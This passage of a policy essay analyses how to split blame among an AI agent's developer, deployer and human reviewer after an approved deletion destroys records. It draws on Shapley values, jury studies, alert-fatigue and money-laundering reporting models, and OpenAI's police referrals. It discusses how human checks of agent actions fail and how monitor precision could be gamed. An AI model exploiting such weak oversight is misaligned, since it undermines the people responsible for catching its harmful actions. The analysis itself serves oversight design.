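The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a loss into shares that add up to the whole. Each party's share is the extra loss that appears when it joins the others, averaged over every possible order of joining. If a loss occurs only when three parties all act, the last to join accounts for the whole loss in each order. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each party's share is a third.

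That is no better at ranking the parties than the responsibility score. The method is more useful when applied to the losses people could have expected before the incident, because some combinations of carelessness are much worse than others. Assume, as before, that 20 of the 100 daily flags are deletions, and that the expected loss is $2,000 for each unchecked deletion and $125 for any other unchecked flag. The deployer could have hired a second reviewer, the developer could have made deletions recoverable without loss, and the reviewer could have checked the riskiest flags first instead of in the order they arrived.

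| Who fell short | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or only the reviewer, the developer or both | $0 |
| Deployer only | $1,000 |
| Deployer and reviewer | $2,800 |
| Deployer and developer | $3,500 |
| All three | $14,000 |

The loss is zero if the deployer hires a second reviewer, because someone then checks every flag. If the deployer doesn't, but every other party does its part, the reviewer can safely skip the 20 recoverable deletions and has to leave only eight other flags unchecked, at a loss of $125 each.

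In the order deployer, developer, reviewer, the charges are $1,000, $2,500 and $10,500. Averaging over all six orders gives the deployer $6,050, the developer $4,150 and the reviewer $3,800, or 43%, 30% and 27%. Their shares of the $50,000 loss are therefore about $21,600, $14,800 and $13,600.

The calculation gives the reviewer 27% of the blame on the assumption that they knew deletions were riskier. If all the flags looked alike and nobody had explained the difference, the reviewer was not at fault for taking them in order. Without the reviewer, the deployer's share becomes 60% and the developer's 40%. Somebody must therefore decide what each party should have done before applying the method. The method also makes no distinction between a tired employee's rushed choice and a staffing decision that a manager repeats every morning.

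### How people assign blame in practice

Jurors don't use either formula, and unlike the reviewer, they know what happened next. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each outcome had been. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those told that the British had won put it at 57%, though he asked them to judge from the rest of the account. This is hindsight bias, and a juror looking at the 61st flag would be as prone to it as a manager applying the substitution test.

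Radiologists have the same trouble with X-rays. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, they are hard to persuade that a trained specialist could reasonably have missed it. Jurors would react in much the same way to an enlarged screenshot of the command that caused the damage, with the database name circled.

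People also seem to blame humans more than machines when both make mistakes. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found this when they asked people about crashes in which a driver and a car shared control. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If an agent proposes a disastrous deletion and a reviewer approves it, both have made mistakes, so a jury may well blame the reviewer more than the facts justify. The Benavides jury put most of the fault on the driver, but he was looking for his phone, and one verdict can't show whether bias played any part.

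The closest experiments to an override case concern radiologists who disagreed with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public judged invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The results for the brain bleed were:

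| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not | Nearly 75% |

In Bernstein's study, the radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when an AI had got it right than when there was no AI. Bernstein warns of an "AI penalty". He also found that giving participants the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic, including to radiologists who had contradicted the AI. For a reviewer, the equivalent figure is the warning's precision, meaning the share of flags that were correct. A defence lawyer should tell the jury if 99 flags in 100 were false, but can prove this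 only if someone has measured it.

A 2026 follow-up by members of the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a case in which the radiologist had read the scan either once or twice before reaching the same wrong conclusion. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who read it once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI had missed the abnormality too. The result suggests that a record of a reviewer opening a command twice could help the reviewer in court even if the second look added nothing.

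All these participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and decide together. The experiments also don't quite match an agent reviewer's position, since the reviewer in the worked case followed one AI (the agent) and overrode another (the monitor). Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, who found the jury pool surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI. But because the monitor turned out to be right, the penalty for disagreeing with an AI is probably the bigger danger for the reviewer.

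### A split for the worked case

On the facts given so far, the reviewer could defensibly be assigned 5–15% of the blame, the deployer 60–75% and the developer 15–30%. The provisional split of 10%, 70% and 20% falls near the middle of these ranges.

The reviewer's share should be well below the 27% from the Shapley calculation, because the reviewer didn't have time to check every flag, and testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer should still bear some blame, because 82 seconds was less than a fair share of the available time, and checking flags was the reviewer's whole job. The deployer should bear more than 43%, because it set the workload, gave the agent permission to delete customer records, and could have kept deleted records recoverable for much less than the expected losses. The developer could have made recovery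 the default, and it knew that people approve prompts by habit, but it didn't know how this deployer had staffed the job.

These percentages are a judgment, and another careful person could move each of them by ten points. Some facts would move them much further.

| What the investigator finds | Reviewer | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the facts already given | 10% | 70% | 20% |
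| All flags looked alike, and the prompt expired after 90 seconds | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| The reviewer approved the earlier flags in seconds and had hours to spare | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| A message shows that the reviewer knew the records were live and approved anyway | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| The deployer had switched off recoverable deletion, which the developer provided by default | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| The developer knew its agent confused live and test databases, and told no customers | 5% | 50% | 45% |

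The deployer keeps 25% even if the reviewer was reckless, because it required only one person's approval to destroy records that nobody could restore. The developer's 45% follows American's complaint about Jeppesen and Honeywell. A supplier that knows about a defect and doesn't disclose it deserves more of the blame than one that failed to foresee it, and a customer can't plan around an undisclosed defect.

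These findings matter much more to the reviewer than to the companies, because the reviewer could lose the job over them. The reviewer bears none of the blame if the prompt expired after 90 seconds and the flags all looked alike, but 35% of it if there were hours to respond. Where each company pays its own share, the deployer covers the reviewer's fault as well as its own, so the amount it owes the customer rises only from $37,500 to $42,500 between the two cases.

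## Choosing a blame rule that does not spoil the records

If the two companies in the worked case lose in court, both will change their software based on why they lost. If a warning on the screen would have excused the developer, the developer will add warnings. If the court treated a flag as proof that the deployer knew of the danger, the deployer will flag less and write less down. If the reviewer was fired for going ahead despite a flag, other reviewers will reject everything flagged or type whatever reason looks safest. The next investigator will then have to work from logs distorted by how blame was assigned in this case.

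### A company deciding how much to flag

Suppose one company decides which agent actions to flag and pays whatever the blame rule requires. As before, each day there are 20 deletions, each 4% likely to be dangerous, and 80 other actions, each 0.25% likely. There are also 400 routine actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. On average, 1.04 actions a day are dangerous, and each one that gets through costs $50,000. The reviewer can check 72 flags a day, can't tell them apart, and catches 90% of the dangerous actions among those they check.

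The first rule excuses a company that gave a warning, so the company pays only for dangers it didn't flag. The second treats a flag as proof that the company had notice of the danger, so it pays only for dangers it flagged and failed to stop.

| What the company flags | Total loss per day | Company pays if a warning excuses it | Company pays if a flag proves notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $52,000 | $52,000 | $0 |
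| The 20 deletions | $16,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| The usual 100 actions | $19,600 | $2,000 | $17,600 |
| All 500 actions | $45,300 | $0 | $45,300 |

In the second row, the reviewer checks all 20 deletions and stops 0.72 of the 0.8 dangerous ones. The 0.08 the reviewer misses cost $4,000 a day, and the 0.24 dangerous ones that nobody flagged cost another $12,000.

The first rule leads the company to flag everything and pay nothing, while its customers lose $45,300 a day. The second leads it to flag nothing, which does even more harm. Flagging only the deletions does the least harm of these four choices, but neither rule gives the company a reason to do so. A second reviewer, at $280 a day, could check the rest of the usual 100 flags and cut the total loss to $7,000. Under the first rule, the company would save nothing by hiring one, because it is already excused for everything it flagged.

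Courts don't apply either rule this crudely, and companies also lose customers when things go wrong. The model shows the direction of the incentives but gives little information about their size.

Making the company pay for every loss, whatever the log contains, would remove the reason to distort the flags. The company would still have a motive to hide that its agent caused the loss, and careless customers would have less reason to keep backups. The rule also would not help an employer decide whether to discipline a reviewer.

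A rule that counts every override against staff distorts a different part of the log. Most of the overrides that pharmacists assessed in the Boston intensive care units were appropriate, so this rule would have punished mainly correct decisions. Staff can protect themselves by obeying every warning, which in a hospital may mean withholding a drug that the patient needs. They can also pick a stock reason, such as the "will take precautions" that filled the log in Birmingham. When a jury convicted RaDonda Vaught in 2022, the American Nurses Association warned that criminalising mistakes would discourage nurses from reporting them, but nobody has measured the effect well.

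### Legal fear and drug alerts

The best-documented case of warnings multiplying for legal reasons comes from prescribing software. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues wrote in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that vendors sharply limited hospitals' ability to switch alerts off because they feared being sued over a removed warning that could have prevented a harmful prescription. Susan Ridgely and Michael Greenberg, of the research organisation RAND, described a similar bind for doctors in 2012. Doctors get far more drug-interaction alerts than they can use, and each one they override could become evidence in a malpractice suit.

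Kesselheim's group thought the vendors' fear was exaggerated. They read product liability law as allowing a vendor to offer fewer, better-chosen warnings without much legal risk, but they still wanted regulation and agreed guidelines on which warnings matter most. Ridgely and Greenberg also favoured an agreed list of clinically important interactions, which doctors and vendors could cite in court.

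Both papers are legal analyses that give good reasons to think liability keeps useless alerts on the screen, but neither estimates how many alerts it accounts for. Some would exist without it, because adding a drug pair to a database takes almost no work, while an expert has to spend time deciding that the pair is harmless.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Banks have a similar problem when they report money laundering. American banks must send the Treasury's financial crime office, FinCEN, a suspicious activity report about any transfer they find suspicious. Authorities fine banks for failing to report laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Takáts (2006) showed how raising those fines can make the reports less useful.

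The model goes like this:

1. A transfer is either laundering or legal. The bank can pay to look at it, and then sees a sign that is usually right but sometimes wrong.
2. The bank decides whether to report. A report is short, so it can't convey how suspicious the bank was.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report. It decides how hard to investigate, and investigates harder when laundering is more likely.
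4. If the government proves laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

In an invented example of this result, a bank handles 10,000 transfers, 100 of which are laundering, and the bank's warning sign is right 90% of the time. It marks 1,080 transfers as suspicious, of which 90 are laundering. The other 8,920 look clean, but 10 of them are laundering. Checking a transfer costs the bank $5, and a report costs $100. The government uncovers 1% of unreported laundering.

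A transfer that looks clean has a 10 in 8,920 chance of being laundering, and if it is, the government has a 1 in 100 chance of finding out. If the fine is $8.92 million, the expected fine for staying silent is $100, the same as the cost of a report. If the fine is any higher, it is cheaper for the bank to report every transfer, including those it believes are legal.

The fine can also be too low. Checking every transfer and reporting the suspicious ones costs an average of $15.80 per transfer, so the bank won't do it unless the fine is at least about $176,000.

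| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Reports | Share that are laundering | Launderers prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under about $20,000 | Doesn't look | 0 | None filed | 9 |
| $176,000 to $8.92 million | Reports what looks suspicious | 1,080 | 8.3% | 67 |
| Over $8.92 million | Reports everything | 10,000 | 1% | 9 |

(Between $20,000 and $176,000, this simple version of the model settles on no single outcome.)

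The government catches as few launderers when the bank reports everything as when the bank reports nothing. In the middle row, the government can concentrate on 1,080 transfers and uncover 74% of the laundering among them. In the bottom row, it has 10,000 reports that all look alike, and investigating each one thoroughly isn't worth the cost.

Fines should therefore fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates unreported transfers harder and the same fine puts more pressure on the bank. Takáts argues that the Patriot Act of 2001, which raised fines after the September 11 attacks, may have been a mistake for this reason. He suggests lower fines, a period free of fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the highest safe fine, to $17.84 million. He also applies the idea to product warnings.

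His data fit the model loosely. Fines of all kinds rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks and other depository institutions filed about 20,000 more reports each year from 1997 to 2000, and about 45,000 more each year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But the decline began before FinCEN imposed its first fines for missing reports in 2002. The FBI also moved agents from ordinary crime to terrorism after September 2001. Either fact could weaken the link between more reports and fewer prosecutions.

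FinCEN received fewer than 700,000 reports in 2004 and about 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year. Part of the growth comes from more electronic payments and from new kinds of business that have to report. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions about 2017 and found that investigators followed up a median of 4% of the reports each institution filed. The institute's members would like to file fewer reports, and the figure leaves out searches by investigators who didn't contact the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used the banks' reports in investigations. The collection as a whole may therefore be useful even if most reports never help an investigation.

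Other evidence goes against a simple crying-wolf effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks reported more, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. In the model, Italian penalties were probably still in the middle row. TD Bank shows what can happen in the top row. In October 2024 it agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years.

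In October 2025, FinCEN and the US banking regulators tried to reduce paperwork by telling banks that they needn't document a decision not to file a report. But those notes are a bank's nearest equivalent to an override log, and investigators will lack them when a dismissed alert turns out to have been right.

### Alarms that people switched off

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Three months later Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, told a federal inquiry that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors could still detect gas or fire and alert a control panel, but couldn't set off the alarm for the whole rig. He said managers hadn't wanted false alarms to wake people at three in the morning.

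Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the setting was deliberate and accepted practice at sea, and that the bridge crew could sound the alarm by hand. Both accounts agree on the setting. The case is good evidence that frequent false alarms lead people to suppress warnings, but neither account mentions a fear of lawsuits.

There is less evidence that fear of blame reduces record-keeping, partly because a company that decides to write less down seldom records that decision. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can raise worries about surveillance and meet resistance from staff.

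A company can also keep the records and resist handing them over. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI may have a sound legal objection, but the regulator has to work without those documents while the dispute lasts.

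### Police referrals after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. Sixteen days after the attack, the company's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff had seen no "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to consider calling the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria.

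OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) keeps the same main test, an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Automated systems flag an account, trained staff read the conversation in context, and a small share of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. An investigator who compared 2025 and 2026 referrals under the same label would therefore be comparing two different thresholds.

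O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the attack. That could matter in the lawsuits, because the American rule against using later repairs as proof of negligence covers measures taken after the injury. A change made between the ban and the shooting might fall outside it. Claimants will also want to quote her statement that OpenAI would now refer the account. If a company's improvements are used as evidence against it, it might hesitate to tighten a threshold or to admit that it had.

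OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but didn't say how many led to arrests, how many concerned a specific person, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Outsiders can't work out the referrals' precision from this information.

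One of the two news reports it linked to in support is about a Brazilian farmer whom police arrested over an alleged plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. A court case may yet show that the referral saved a life. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were missing, investigators couldn't tell from the file whether the chatbot had discouraged him, encouraged him or suggested part of the plan.

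For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports about child safety in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and fines those that knowingly don't. No such federal law covers threats of violence. Some of the difference arises because software can match a known image far more reliably than it can recognise a credible threat, but the comparison gives some idea of how many reports a legal duty can produce.

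OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), an advertisement by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing the company. This concern serves OpenAI's interests, but the Brazilian case shows how badly a referral can harm the person referred. An opinion piece, *AI needs clearer standards and transparency, not more police reporting*, argues that Canada should demand consistent standards from AI companies instead of a lower threshold for referrals.

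Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). If the final rules punish only missed threats, companies will have the same incentive as Takáts's bank. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but, according to Rijo, hasn't committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. The share of referrals that police found worth pursuing would be more useful than either figure.

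### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to protect companies that look for their own mistakes. In 2000, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico studied firms that audit their own compliance with environmental law. A firm that fears what an audit will find will audit too little, but if the regulator forgives whatever the audit finds, the firm has less reason to obey the law. They proposed making the fine depend on how hard the firm had looked. Since a regulator can't see effort, it could judge by how the violation came to light, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm fixed it.

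In the worked case, that would mean a lower penalty for a deployer that had tested its reviewers, found that they missed most dangers in the afternoon, and hired someone, but not for one that had found the same problem and done nothing. The test results would stay available to the injured customer, unlike statements under aviation's confidential reporting scheme, so the customer would lose at most some punitive damages.

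Penalties for missing logs deter deletion only if they are large enough. If a log would make the deployer liable for $50,000 and a court discovers half of all deletions, the penalty must exceed $100,000, or deleting the log will cost less on average than keeping it. A penalty that size would be harsh on a firm that lost a disk by accident. It also would not cover events that a company chose never to record. To cover those, a regulator has to list the fields that a log must contain, and somebody has to pay to store them and protect the personal data in them.

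Publishing precision would let buyers and courts compare monitors, but it would also give deployers a reason to game the figure. The deployer in the worked case has 100 flags a day and a precision of 1%. If it also flagged 100 harmless breaches of a trivial rule each day and counted them as correct, its precision would rise to 50.5% without making anyone safer. It could also raise its precision by keeping only the flags it was most sure of, which would let more dangers through unflagged.

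Random audits of overrides are harder to game, and they remove hindsight bias because auditors judge each decision before anyone knows the outcome. Auditors can also compare the typed reason with what was on the screen, so a stock reason no longer protects the reviewer. A small sample costs little. If two experts each spent 15 minutes a day on one approval, at $120 an hour, the audits would cost $60 a day, or $15,000 over 250 working days. A random sample of all approvals would contain only two or three real dangers in that time. If the auditors sampled only deletions, they could expect ten, which is enough to notice a serious problem but too few to rank individual reviewers.

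A limit on flags per reviewer directly limits each reviewer's workload. In the worked case, the limit would be 72 a day. The deployer could meet it by hiring a second reviewer for about $70,000 a year, or by dropping the 28 flags least likely to matter. In the model, flagging the 20 deletions and 52 of the other actions would cut the loss to about $10,200 a day, roughly half the loss from the usual 100 flags. Control rooms already have benchmarks of this kind for alarms. But a fixed number is crude, since some flags take ten seconds to review and others take an hour. A deployer could also meet the limit without reducing the work by bundling ten actions into one flag.

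These remedies work better together, because a limit without an audit encourages bundling, and an audit is of little use if the company can delete records it doesn't like.

### A candidate rule

An override should count against a reviewer only if the warning was informative and the reviewer had the time, the authority and a working means to act on it. The party that holds the log should have to prove all four conditions.

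A warning is informative if warnings that looked the same to the reviewer had been right often enough to be worth checking. In the worked case, a 1% chance of losing $50,000 justifies a $10 check, so the 61st flag was informative. The deployer couldn't rely on the 4% figure for deletions if the screen showed every flag in the same yellow box. The time condition is harder to meet, because 100 five-minute checks don't fit into six hours. The deployer would have to show that this reviewer still had five minutes for this flag, for example with a log of earlier approvals made in seconds. If it can't, the reviewer's provisional 10% of the blame moves to the deployer, which lets the reviewer keep their job without changing what the customer collects.

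In Vaught's case, the rule would have excluded the override as evidence against her unless the hospital's cabinet logs showed that the cabinet's warnings were informative. Her failure to read the vial would still have been evidence against her.

The rule can also cover a company that cites its own warning in its defense. The company would be excused for a flagged danger only if it proved that somebody had a fair chance to act, and it would still pay for dangers it didn't flag. In the model, its daily payments would be $52,000 for flagging nothing, $12,000 for flagging the deletions, $16,000 for the usual 100 and $44,500 for all 500. The company's cheapest choice is now also the least harmful. Hiring the second reviewer would lower its daily cost further, to $2,280 including wages.

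Small deployers can object that measuring the precision of their flags costs too much. Having two experts spend five minutes each on 1,000 past flags would cost $20,000, which a firm with one agent and six employees can't spare. But the firm needs proof only if it wants to blame the reviewer or rely on the warning, and it can avoid the expense by accepting the fault. If it does want proof, a smaller sample will do, because it doesn't need a precise figure. Checking 300 flags would cost $6,000 and, at a true precision of 1%, would have a 95% chance of including at least one real danger, which is enough to suggest that the flags are worth checking. For a standard product, the developer could measure precision across many customers and publish it, although a figure from other customers' databases may not apply to the firm's own.

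A more serious objection is that deployers could game the precision figure, because it affects who pays under this rule. A deployer benefits from a high figure when it blames its reviewer, but from a low one when a customer accuses it of ignoring its own flags. A court should therefore hold the deployer to a definition of precision that was fixed before the incident and counts only real dangers, not planted tests. An outside auditor can check this, but can't check how many dangers the monitor never flagged without a lot of expert work. Experts would have to examine about 30,000 of the routine actions in the model to have a 95% chance of finding even one missed danger.

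Staff may also object to being monitored, because a deployer that must prove a reviewer had time will want to record when the reviewer opened each command, how long they looked at it and when they took breaks. Some of this monitoring is unavoidable, but the rule only requires the deployer to show how much time was available for each flag, which it can work out from the queue and the rota. A court could therefore refuse to give extra weight to camera footage or keystroke counts.

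The rule will also let some careless people off. A reviewer who knows that the deployer can't prove how much time they had could approve everything unread and face no consequences when an approval leads to an accident. Planted tests and random audits would expose them over a few months, and the employer could act without waiting for an accident. Where the employer runs neither, careless and overworked reviewers will leave the same log, and both will keep their jobs under this rule.
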